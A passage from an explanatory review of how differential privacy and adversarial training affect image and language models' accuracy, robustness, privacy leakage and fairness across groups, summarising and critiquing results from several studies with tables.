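| Private | 1/16 | 91.8% | 78.9% |
| Private | 1/4 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |

A developer who tuned the private model only for clean accuracy would choose a rate of 1/2. Compared with a rate of 1/64, this raises clean accuracy by 3.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by 54 points.

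The most robust private model is 1.5 points more accurate under attack than the best ordinary model, but 4.9 points less accurate on clean images. Bu and Zhang describe private models as Pareto optimal, meaning that no ordinary model is better on both measures. Only two of the eight learning rates they list for private models in this experiment produce a model that meets that description.

The researchers tuned both models at a radius of 2/255. The private model's lead was larger at 4/255, where it scored 68.9% and the ordinary model scored 53.6%.

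### Why clipping might help

Bu and Zhang also analyse a simple task with two equally common classes. Each feature has mean θ and standard deviation Ks in the positive class, and mean −θ and standard deviation s in the negative class, where K is greater than 1. The classifier adds a number b to the sum of the features and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero, and b is the only parameter it learns.

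Without an attacker, the best boundary lies close to the compact negative class, which leaves room for the spread-out positive class. An attacker who can shift every feature by r moves both classes the same distance towards each other. That distance is K times as many standard deviations for the negative class as for the positive class, so the best boundary under attack is further from the negative class, which corresponds to a lower b.

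Ordinary training pulls b up because the positive class, which is harder to classify, produces larger gradients. If clipping shortens every gradient to the same length, this difference disappears, and b can stay at the lower, more robust value. Bu and Zhang prove that any b below the best ordinary value gives the most robust linear classifier at some radius.

That theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to any classifier whose b is too low, private or not, and the radius in question may not be useful. The argument about clipping also leaves out the noise. Once every gradient has the same length, the pulls of the two classes cancel whatever the value of b, so clipping allows b to take the robust value but doesn't steer training towards it. Chen and colleagues described the same kind of stalling. The analysis shows that a private classifier can be robust, but not that DP-SGD tends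 to produce one.

### Were the attacks strong enough?

There is good reason to doubt the high robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, because ordinary pretrained networks usually fail under very small attacks. The original CLIP, for example, scored 0.0% at 2/255 in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. It would be surprising if a plain linear classifier on SimCLRv2's features kept about 80%.

When Bu and Zhang applied adversarial training to the final linear layer alone, without privacy, the model scored 93.4% on clean images and 67.0% under attack at 8/255. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training in every layer scored 87.0% and 53.5%. Training only the last layer shouldn't work so well, because it can't repair features that an attacker has already corrupted. The attack may have been too weak, or it may have altered the features instead of the pixels.

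All the attacks in the study use gradients, so they can't rule out the gradient masking that Boenisch and colleagues found. Masking seems less likely because robust accuracy fell to about 1% at 16/255, and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size gave almost the same results as standard PGD. But a gradient-free attack would be a better test.

The study's other datasets give mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, the private network at ε = 2 scored 54.6% under an 8/255 attack and the ordinary one 47.2%. On CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the researchers trained whole networks to tell whether a face was smiling. Under a 2/255 attack, a ResNet-18 scored about 1% with or without privacy. Neither model is robust at that score, though Bu and Zhang count the result as private models being nearly as robust as ordinary ones. Under a milder ℓ2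 attack of size 0.25, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 66.9% and the private one 47.0% at ε = 2, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 12 on clean images.

Private training therefore doesn't always weaken robustness, but these experiments are poor evidence that it can replace adversarial training.

### Does adversarial training weaken privacy?

Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarially trained models were more vulnerable to membership inference than ordinary ones. In adversarial training, a network learns to give the right answer throughout a small region around each training image. If that region crosses the decision boundary that ordinary training would produce, the boundary has to bend around that one image. The image then has more influence on the finished model, so its presence in the training data is easier to detect.

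An attacker could exploit this in the CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained, which correctly classified 93% of altered training images and 44% of altered test images. Suppose the attacker alters an image and guesses that it was in the training set if the network still classifies it correctly. The guess is right for 93% of members and 56% of non-members, or about 75% of the time if the two groups are equal in size. With unaltered images, the network correctly classified 99.8% of training images and 83.5% of test images, so the same method is right only 58% of the time.

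He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, link privacy to the size of the gradients. For each training step t, they divide the length of the largest gradient in adversarial training by that of the largest gradient in ordinary training. They call this ratio Iₜ and combine the values over T steps:

I = [ (1/T) × Σ Iₜ⁴ ]^(1/4)

The fourth power gives most of the weight to the steps with the largest ratios. If the ratio is 1 in half of the steps and 3 in the other half, I is about 2.5. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, higher values of I came with higher robust accuracy. They also prove that their values of ε and δ rise with I.

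Those values aren't a privacy guarantee like DP-SGD's, because training adds no noise of a known size. The proof instead models the natural randomness of batch selection as Laplace noise. The result is better read as an explanation of why larger gradients expose individual examples.

Thakkar and colleagues later found that the effect varies between datasets. They attacked four-layer networks trained for 200 passes through the data, using each network's confidence to guess whether an example had been in its training set. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

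| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| Adversarial | 77.7% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| DP-SGD | 50.2% | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Both | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50.4% |

Adversarial training made the attack more accurate on CIFAR-10 and less accurate on Fashion-MNIST. On both datasets, the attack was more accurate against the network that overfitted, which was the robust network on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary one on Fashion-MNIST. The robust CIFAR-10 network became easier to attack than the ordinary one only after about 100 passes through the training data, as the gap between its training and test accuracy grew.

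With DP-SGD, the attack did little better than guessing on every dataset. However, its accuracy is an average, so a few people's records could still be easy to identify, and a more powerful attack might find them.

### Reconstructing faces from a model

Model inversion is an attempt to reconstruct what the training images look like. Two studies from 2026 tested it on face-recognition networks. The attacker has a copy of the network and a separate image generator. The attacker starts with random faces and adjusts the generator's input until the network identifies the generated face as the target person. Another face classifier then tests whether the reconstruction looks like that person.

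Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that defences against inversion make networks less robust. BiDO and MID, two of these defences, penalise a network for depending too closely on its input images, and TL-DMI trains fewer of its parameters on the private images. These are the results for one network, a ResNet-152, on the FaceScrub dataset:

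| Defence | Recognisable reconstructions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (r = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |

Across 18 models, a regression on clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three radii explained about 95% of the variation in leakage. A close fit is easier to get with four predictors and so few models. The radii are also tiny, since a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. At the usual radius of 8/255, every network, including the undefended ones, had a robust accuracy of zero.

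An experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Torp and colleagues altered photographs of one person until the network identified the person as someone else, then trained the network to give that wrong name, alongside ordinary training on unaltered photographs. This teaches the network to rely on the fragile patterns that adversarial training suppresses. It cut the share of recognisable reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%, probably because those patterns help to classify a face but don't look like one.

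Some other defences seemed to escape the trade-off only because the attacks on them were too weak. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. On FaceScrub, recognisable reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS and from 40.1% to 87.3% for one called Trap-MID. With the stronger attacks, and a more robust classifier to evaluate the reconstructions, the regression explained 74% of the variation among models it hadn't been fitted to, up from 60%.

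Adversarial training appears to make inversion easier or harder depending on which classifier evaluates the reconstructed images. An ordinary classifier recognised 82.3% of the reconstructions from an undefended network and 67.6% of those from an adversarially trained one. On the same two sets of images, an adversarially trained classifier recognised 46.3% and 93.4% respectively. Each classifier may be better at recognising images made from the kind of pattern it relies on. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier as ground truth, and a test with human viewers would help to settle the question.

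None of these defences provides DP, so the trade-off doesn't show that a DP guarantee must reduce robustness. Inversion also measures a different kind of leakage from the one DP limits. When Torp and colleagues shuffled the labels, a network memorised 99.6% of them, yet the inversion attack failed. When they deleted 97.8% of the pixels from the training images, 59.2% of the reconstructions were still recognisable. The attack recovers what a network has learned about a person's general appearance. If the privacy unit is one photograph, DP isn't designed to hide what the network can learn from many photographs of the same person.

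### Putting both into one training step

DP-SGD has to limit each record's total contribution to an update to keep its privacy guarantee. Adversarial training makes this harder because it creates new images from the private ones. DP-Adv (Bu, Li and Zhao, 2021) replaces each image in the batch with exactly one copy, altered to increase the current network's loss, then takes an ordinary DP-SGD step.

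Each alteration depends only on the image and the current network, which is already private. Adding or removing one record therefore still changes the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, so the ordinary privacy accounting applies.

Thakkar and colleagues say that DP-Adv lacks a formal guarantee, and worry that the many altered copies of an image used during training could together reveal more about it. The standard proof seems to cover this, because the privacy accounting already includes every step in which the image may appear. They checked for leakage by running membership inference on each class separately, which was right 50% to 52% of the time, but this doesn't test whether repeated copies of one image reveal more about it.

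A developer who trains on several altered copies of each image has to average the copies' gradients before clipping, as De and colleagues did with cropped and flipped images. The privacy guarantee would also weaken if the developer computed one alteration from the whole batch and applied it to every image, because each image would then affect the gradients of all the others.

Clipping may also make joint training less accurate. Adversarial training tends to produce larger gradients, so clipping to the same norm shrinks them more.

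### PixelDP and StoBatch

PixelDP, a method that Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, borrows the mathematics of DP to defend against altered inputs. It treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The network adds noise to the image or to a hidden layer and averages its class scores over many runs. For any permitted alteration v, the average score of each class k then satisfies

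score of k on x ≤ e^ε′ × (score of k on x + v) + δ′

An alteration can therefore lower the top class's score and raise another's, each by a factor of at most about e^ε′. If the top score is more than e^(2ε′) times the next one, with a small allowance for δ′, the prediction can't change. At ε′ = 0.5 the required ratio is about 2.7, so scores of 70% and 20% meet it, but 60% and 30% don't.

Here ε′ limits the influence of pixels in the image the network is classifying, not that of the training records. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, state that PixelDP doesn't protect the training data.

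StoBatch aims to make a model both robust and private. It adds noise to every training image once, before training, and creates adversarial examples only from the noisy images. Further noise protects a hidden layer and the labels. In the paper that introduced it, StoBatch averaged 45.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 2,000 steps, compared with 29.1% for an earlier combination of PixelDP and DP-SGD. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 29.8% and 9.0%.

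These figures are hard to believe. StoBatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 fell by only 4.8 points as the attack size rose from about 6/255 to 64/255, which is a quarter of the full range of each colour value. Under the criteria of Boenisch and colleagues, an attack that hardly improves as its limit grows is a sign of masked gradients. Masked gradients could weaken all four attacks that Phan and colleagues used, because all four rely on gradients.

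### Do the losses add up?

Thakkar and colleagues compare the two protections most directly, using DP-Adv for joint training. The perturbation radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.25 on MNIST.

| Dataset | ε | DP-SGD: clean | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust | Both: clean | Both: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.7% | 99.1% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 73.2% |
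| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 81.9% | 85.7% | 76.7% | 72.5% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 54.6% | 66.0% | 33.7% | 43.1% | 24.4% |

The comparison omits the clean accuracy of an unprotected network, so it doesn't show directly whether the joint loss exceeds the sum of the two separate losses. On Fashion-MNIST, the joint loss would equal the sum if the unprotected network scored 95.1%, and exceed it if the network scored less. The small unprotected network that Bu and Zhang trained on this dataset scored 89.8%, so the joint loss is probably larger than the sum. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 77.5%, which a small network might or might not reach. On MNIST, adversarial training lowers accuracy by almost nothing, and the joint loss is about the same as the loss from DP-SGD alone.

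Adding DP-SGD to adversarial training also lowered robust accuracy on all three datasets. Robust accuracy fell by 21 points on MNIST and 30 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 4 and 13 for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell more, by 23 points compared with 9 for robust accuracy.

With public pretraining, the answer depends on how the developer tunes the models. These are clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 for Bu and Zhang's linear classifiers, with ε = 2 for the private ones:

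| Training | Tuned for clean accuracy | Tuned for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| DP-SGD | 92.9% | 89.7% |
| Adversarial | – | 93.4% |
| Both | – | 90.5% |

Compared with the models tuned for clean accuracy, DP-SGD loses 1.7 points and adversarial training loses 1.1, while the two together lose 4.1, more than the sum of the separate losses. Compared with the models tuned for robustness, DP-SGD loses 4.6 points and adversarial training loses 0.9, while the two together lose 3.8. This is less than DP-SGD loses alone, so adding adversarial training to it slightly raised clean accuracy. The same patterns appear at ε = 4 and ε = 8.

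Pretraining matters far more than this difference. The jointly trained linear classifier scores 90.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2, while the small network trained from scratch scores 43.1% at ε = 3. This comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful attack results. However, the linear classifier also had an easier task, training at a radius of only 2/255. Its privacy guarantee, like that of other publicly pretrained models, covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

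## Do the losses fall evenly on classes and groups?

The losses often fall unevenly, and an average can hide this. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by 20 points for a group that makes up 10% of people, and by 1 point for everyone else. The average loss is only 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 points.

Adversarial training reduces accuracy most on classes that were already hard to recognise, even when all classes are equally common. Differentially private training can also reduce accuracy most on rare or difficult groups. With good public pretraining, though, some private models perform about as evenly across groups as non-private models do.

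### Rare groups under private training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained classifiers on data in which some groups were much rarer than others:

| Task | Common group | Rare group | ε | Effect of DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a photograph | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 | Larger loss on darker-skinned faces |
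| Positive or negative tweet | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no loss on the first group, a clear loss on the second |
| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Little loss on large classes, more on small ones |
| Handwritten digit | About 6,000 of each other digit | 500 8s | 6.23 | 2s: 99% to 98%; 8s: 97% to 77% |

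The results for the digits almost exactly match the example above. If the other digits lost as much accuracy as the 2s, the average loss on a test set with equal numbers of each digit would be 2.9 points.

The results on people are harder to interpret. The darker-skinned faces came from a different photo collection, so the two groups differed in more than skin colour. To speed up training on tweets, the researchers gave 90% of them an emoji that indicated both the sentiment and the group. That test therefore partly measures how well a private model learns a rare artificial marker.

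Rarity alone doesn't explain which groups lose accuracy. Reptiles were fairly rare among the nature photographs, yet the private model classified them well. The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) reports that group size may not be the main cause, and points to the size of the inputs and their distance from the decision boundary. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that group size doesn't fully explain the differences between groups in private image generators either.

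### How clipping and noise combine

DP-SGD's clipping and noise each did limited harm to accuracy on the 8s when used alone, leaving it at 93%. Using both lowered it to 77%.

A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a norm of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits, which partly made up for the small number of 8s. Clipping each image's gradient to a norm of 1 removes that advantage, so the 8s can shift the summed gradient by at most 2 or 3, while each other digit can shift it by up to about 28. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in every direction, which is about a third of the largest possible shift from the 8s but only 3% of the largest from a common digit.

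Unclipped gradients from the 8s are large enough to outweigh the noise. Clipped gradients are small, but without noise they can still gradually adjust the parts of the network that other digits don't use.

Clipping can also turn the average gradient away from the direction that would reduce a minority's loss. In the earlier example with targets at −3, −3 and 9, shrinking the one large gradient reversed the update. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, identify this change of direction as the most important source of unequal losses. Private training methods other than DP-SGD can also produce unequal losses because, by Feldman's memorisation argument, a private model can't rely heavily on the only example of a rare subpopulation.

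### A theory for two-layer networks

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) derive limits on each group's loss for a simple kind of image. Each image has two patches, one with a feature that identifies the class and one with random noise. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, and all four are perpendicular to one another. The network has one trainable layer, with m filters for each class.

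The central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio:

F = ‖u‖/σₙ

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the group's feature, and σₙ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the averaged gradient (σC/B in the notation used above). For a group that makes up a share γ of n training images, the test loss is at most the sum of three terms, ignoring constants:

- the starting loss, multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero during training
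- 1/(√n × γΛ), which shrinks as the dataset grows
- m/(γΛF), which comes from the privacy noise

The expression Λ = C/(‖u‖ + s√d) describes the effect of clipping, where s is the standard deviation of the image noise and d is the number of values in a patch. Under a fixed privacy budget, more training steps require more noise, so the third term grows with the square root of the number of steps.

Xu and Chen's simulation shows how much the third term can differ between groups. The best-placed group had a feature strength of 4 and made up 44% of the data, while the worst-placed group had a strength of 0.5 and made up 11%. With s√d = 2, the third term is about 13 times as large for the worst-placed group as for the best-placed. The gaps between groups' losses in the simulation widened as the privacy noise increased.

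A larger upper limit doesn't prove a larger loss, but Xu and Chen also derive a lower limit on the expected loss, and it too rises for small groups and weak features. Because the constants are unspecified, this result doesn't show how large the difference between two groups must be.

For an attacker with radius r, the upper limit on the loss gains an extra term:

r × d^(1 − 1/p) × [ TC/m + σₙ√(Td)/m + σ₀√d ]

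T is the number of steps, σ₀ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and p is 2 for an ℓ2 attack or ∞ for an ℓ∞ attack. The middle part comes from privacy noise accumulating in the weights, and larger weights let the same alteration change the output more. This is again only an upper limit, so it shows how DP-SGD could weaken robustness but not that it must, which is consistent with the mixed experimental results.

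The researchers tested the role of feature strength by shrinking MNIST digits inside a padded border and training with differential privacy at ε = 3. As the padding ratio rose from 0% to 75%, clean accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and accuracy under a 4/255 attack fell from 95% to 1%. They don't report results for a non-private network on the same images, so privacy may not be the cause of some or all of the vulnerability to attack.

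The model is much simpler than a real network. It has two classes and no deeper layers, and it assumes that every feature is much stronger than the noise. Because the features are perpendicular, learning a common feature doesn't help the network recognise a rare one, whereas a real network can reuse much of what it learns about common faces on rarer ones. Λ also depends only on the size of the input, so it doesn't capture the effect in the digit experiment, where the rare class had larger gradients and lost more to clipping. In the simulation above, clipping hurts the worst-placed group less than the others.

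### Pretrained models and medical images

Berrada and colleagues argue that unequal losses mostly reflect private models' low accuracy, so they should shrink as private training improves. For groups defined by age, sex, race and insurance, they measured how far the AUC of their pretrained chest X-ray models fell below the overall AUC, averaging over 20 training runs. On MIMIC-CXR at ε = 8, the average shortfalls were about the same as without privacy, even for small groups.

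Their more detailed results are less reassuring. The largest shortfall was greater with privacy than without it among race groups and among sex groups, but smaller among age groups and among insurance groups. The largest shortfalls also tended to grow as ε fell from 8 to 0.5.

Berrada and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, the private network had 81% accuracy and larger differences between classes than an ordinary network with 93%. When they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80% accuracy, the differences were similar to the private network's. This is good evidence that DP-SGD didn't harm particular classes beyond the effect of lower overall accuracy. But a developer deciding whether to use DP-SGD would compare the private network with the 93% one, and in that comparison the weakest classes still lose more accuracy than the others.

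Very rare classes were an exception. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the cat images, about 500, the private network never predicted "cat", though its overall accuracy was still about 75%. With a quarter or half of the cat images, it classified cats about as accurately as ordinary networks with similar overall accuracy.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues later tested a stricter budget on five chest X-ray datasets, grouping patients by sex and into three age bands. The table shows AUC averaged over the five datasets, and the age gap is the difference between the best and worst age bands.

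| Starting point | Average loss at ε ≤ 1 | Worst group's loss | Worst group's AUC at ε ≤ 1 | Age gap, no privacy → ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 11.4 | 49.8 | 4.8 → 3.6 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 17.8 | 17.7 | 61.3 | 6.6 → 6.2 |
| 1.7 billion web images | 12.5 | 15.6 | 66.3 | 5.0 → 6.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels | 5.1 | 5.9 | 78.2 | 3.9 → 4.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels and DP | 7.3 | 9.3 | 69.7 | 6.1 → 7.2 |

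Privacy widened the gap between age groups for three of the five sets of starting weights, by at most about one point. The worst group was usually patients aged 70 or over. The network that started from random weights had the smallest gap because it was close to guessing for every group, so the gap means little without the worst group's score. Pretraining on X-rays raised that score by far more than the gap changed. The study couldn't examine race because its datasets didn't record it.

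Evidence on how the losses differ between groups is still scarce. The 2025 review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* found only a few studies that systematically compared groups at several values of ε.

Small networks without public pretraining give worse results. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested four tabular and two image datasets at ε = 5. DP-SGD significantly widened the accuracy gap between two groups or classes on four of the six. It also widened the AUC gap on four, though not the same four. In income prediction, for instance, the accuracy gap between men and women grew but the AUC gap didn't.

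De Oliveira and colleagues had earlier suggested that these differences needn't appear if developers tune the private model separately. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning raised overall accuracy on all six datasets they tested but removed the extra accuracy gap on only one of the four where it had appeared. They also tried Esipova and colleagues' remedy, which scales all gradients by the same factor to preserve their average direction. After tuning, this method left a smaller accuracy gap than standard DP-SGD on two of the six datasets.

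### Hard classes under adversarial training

CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in every class, so rarity can't explain unequal losses there. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, nevertheless found large ones with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255:

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy (PGD), adversarial training |
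|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| All ten classes | About 93% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

The cat class lost 23.5 points of clean accuracy and the car class lost 4.3, yet the car class gained almost four times as much robustness as the cat class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes across many datasets, architectures and training settings, and adversarial training seemed to make them worse. It attributes the differences partly to the network confusing classes that look alike.

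Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with the same artificial task that Bu and Zhang used, in which one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose a classifier's scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy class, and 2 with a standard deviation of 2 for the hard class. The best threshold is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

An attacker who can shift any score by 1 brings the two class averages to −1 and 1. The best threshold under attack is 0.24, which misclassifies 1.3% of the easy class and 18.9% of the hard class on unaltered inputs. Compared with the best threshold without an attack, average error rises by only 1.6 points, but accuracy falls by 6.8 points on the hard class and rises by 3.6 on the easy class. More data wouldn't help, because each threshold is already the best possible for its setting.

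### What reweighting recovers

Xu and colleagues' remedy repeatedly measures each class's errors on held-out images. If a class does worse than the average by more than a set margin, training either gives its errors more weight or uses a larger radius for its images. These are results on CIFAR-10 with a margin of five points:

| Training | Average clean | Worst class, clean | Average robust | Worst class, robust |
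|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| More weight | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Larger radius | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

(The paper's figures for the worst class's clean accuracy under standard training differ by a point or so, which is why this table has 66.2%.)

Giving a class more weight in training improves its clean accuracy more than its accuracy under attack, because the extra weight mainly trades one kind of error for another within the class. When the researchers put extra weight on keeping deer away from the decision boundary, fewer deer lay close to it, but the network misclassified more unaltered deer.

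Using both changes lowers average clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises the worst class's robust accuracy by 13 points. On SVHN, the combination improves all four measures. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, since the method starts with a network that has already finished adversarial training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* also reports that adjusting the weight of each class lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

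*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff on CIFAR-10, with large gains in robust accuracy for cats and deer and slight losses for some of the strongest classes. Progress is harder to measure on datasets with more classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports robust accuracy for the worst tenth of classes instead of the single worst one.

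Developers can't simply add the same reweighting to DP-SGD. If they multiply an example's clipped gradient by five, that example can shift the sum by 5C, and the noise no longer hides it. If they multiply the gradient before clipping, clipping still limits its norm to C. Giving a rare group more influence therefore requires more noise for everyone or a weaker guarantee for that group.

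## How can losses on different tasks be compared?

No single measure is fair for ranking losses across tasks. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by a similar number of percentage points on CIFAR-10 (7.9) and ImageNet (8.5), but the error rate roughly triples on CIFAR-10 and rises by only half on ImageNet.

The comparison also depends on how strong the protection is. A small loss of accuracy is not a good result if the attacker could barely change the inputs, or if the privacy guarantee covers only one of a person's hundred records.

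### Percentage points and error rates

The table uses Bunzel's figures to compare robust image classifiers with unprotected networks of the same architecture. The error rates are approximate because the reference accuracies are medians and the gaps are means.

| Test | Reference accuracy | Gap (points) | Error rate | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.0% | −7.9 | 4.0% → 11.9% | 3.0 |
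| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.1% | −4.0 | 4.9% → 8.9% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 78.2% | −14.0 | 21.8% → 35.8% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 83.1% | −8.5 | 16.9% → 25.4% | 1.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the largest loss in points, but CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit has by far the largest relative increase in errors.

The loss in percentage points shows how many extra mistakes a model makes, about 79 per 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 85 on ImageNet. It is the better measure when every mistake does the same harm. The ratio of error rates is more useful to a company that pays people to correct mistakes and needs to know how much their work will grow. But the ratio can make a small loss look large. A fall from 99.5% to 98.5% accuracy triples the errors while adding only ten per 1,000 images.

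### The share of above-chance performance

Guessing gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on a four-option test, so equal scores on the two don't represent equal learning. One way to adjust for this is to calculate how much of the unprotected model's advantage over guessing the protected model keeps:

share kept = (protected score − guessing score) / (unprotected score − guessing score)

By this measure, adversarial training again causes about the same accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Robust models keep 91% of the advantage on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet.

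The measure also allows a rough comparison of private models across images and text:

| Private model | Guessing | Private | Unprotected | Loss (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 1, no public data | 10 | 56.4 | 95 | 38.6 | 46.4/85 = 55% |
| EyePACS AUC, ε = 1, pretrained on ImageNet | 50 | 69.34 | 83.61 | 14.3 | 19.34/33.61 = 58% |
| VaultGemma on HellaSwag, ε = 2 | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 22.0 | 14.09/36.04 = 39% |

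CIFAR-10 has the largest loss in points, but VaultGemma keeps the smallest share. The two image results are too close to rank because the private EyePACS score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across three training runs, enough to move its share between 54% and 61%.

The result depends heavily on the two reference scores. On EyePACS, the share kept falls from 58% to 43% if the reference is the best unprotected system (95.1) instead of the same network without privacy. The choice of guessing score can matter even more. On BoolQ, VaultGemma keeps 64% of Gemma 3's advantage over a coin flip, but almost none of the advantage over always answering "yes".

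The three results also come from different kinds of comparison. The EyePACS network is compared with an unprotected version of itself, while VaultGemma is compared with Gemma 3, which was trained on different data and with a newer recipe than the Gemma 2 one that VaultGemma follows. Only the EyePACS network was pretrained on public data. AUC and accuracy are also different scales, so keeping half of the possible gain in one isn't the same as keeping half in the other.

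### Equivalent data, computation and age

Another approach is to ask what would make up for the loss.

By McKenna and colleagues' predictions, a private language model trained on ten times as many records has about the same loss at one sixteenth of the ε.

This exchange rate is based on the assumptions that the new records are as useful as the old ones, that the developer can do the extra computation, and that models with equal loss are equally useful. The last assumption can fail when the task is to learn facts.

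Extra data may not fully make up for the accuracy lost to protection. Raghunathan and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, but its clean accuracy was still 3.4 percentage points below that of a network trained ordinarily on the original 50,000 labelled images.

Ponomareva and colleagues describe a way to measure the effect of privacy by the extra computation needed to maintain accuracy. They assume that, for a fixed clipping norm and number of steps, accuracy depends only on the noise in the averaged gradient, σC/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping norm and B is the batch size. Under this assumption, a developer who quadruples the noise multiplier can keep the same accuracy by making batches four times as large, which takes about four times the computation.

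This works only up to a point, because larger batches stop reducing the noise much at a batch size of around n√(ε/T), where n is the number of records and T is the number of steps. With 10 million records, 10,000 steps and ε = 1, that is about 100,000 records. The method also assumes that large batches don't make the model worse on new data, which earlier researchers had checked for next-word prediction but not for every task.

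A loss can be expressed as a delay, as Google does when it compares VaultGemma with models from "roughly five years ago". Bunzel's figures allow a similar estimate for images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The unprotected WideResNet that Bunzel uses as a reference scored 96.0% in a 2016 paper, so the delay is at least eight years. The leaderboard alone suggests six years, because the best ordinary model it lists for 2018 also scored 93.6%, but it is missing older models.

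An age equivalent also relies on steady progress. The best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 99.37% in 2019 to 99.50% in 2020 and then stopped rising, so a model that lost a tenth of a point could appear several years out of date. Model size also affects the comparison. Google compared two models of similar size, but the robust ImageNet model from AdvXL needed a billion parameters and more than a billion web images to reach 83.9%, a score between the best ordinary results of 2018 and 2019.

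### When equal numbers mean unequal protection

All these units measure only the lost accuracy, not the protection gained. The usual ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10, so the similar losses in points come with different protection. It isn't clear which test is harder, because ImageNet images have many more colour values for an attacker to change.

Two robust models are easiest to compare when they face the same attack at the same radius and norm. Even then, one may have higher clean accuracy and the other higher robust accuracy. Bunzel reports the two accuracies separately because any combined score would hide the choice between them.

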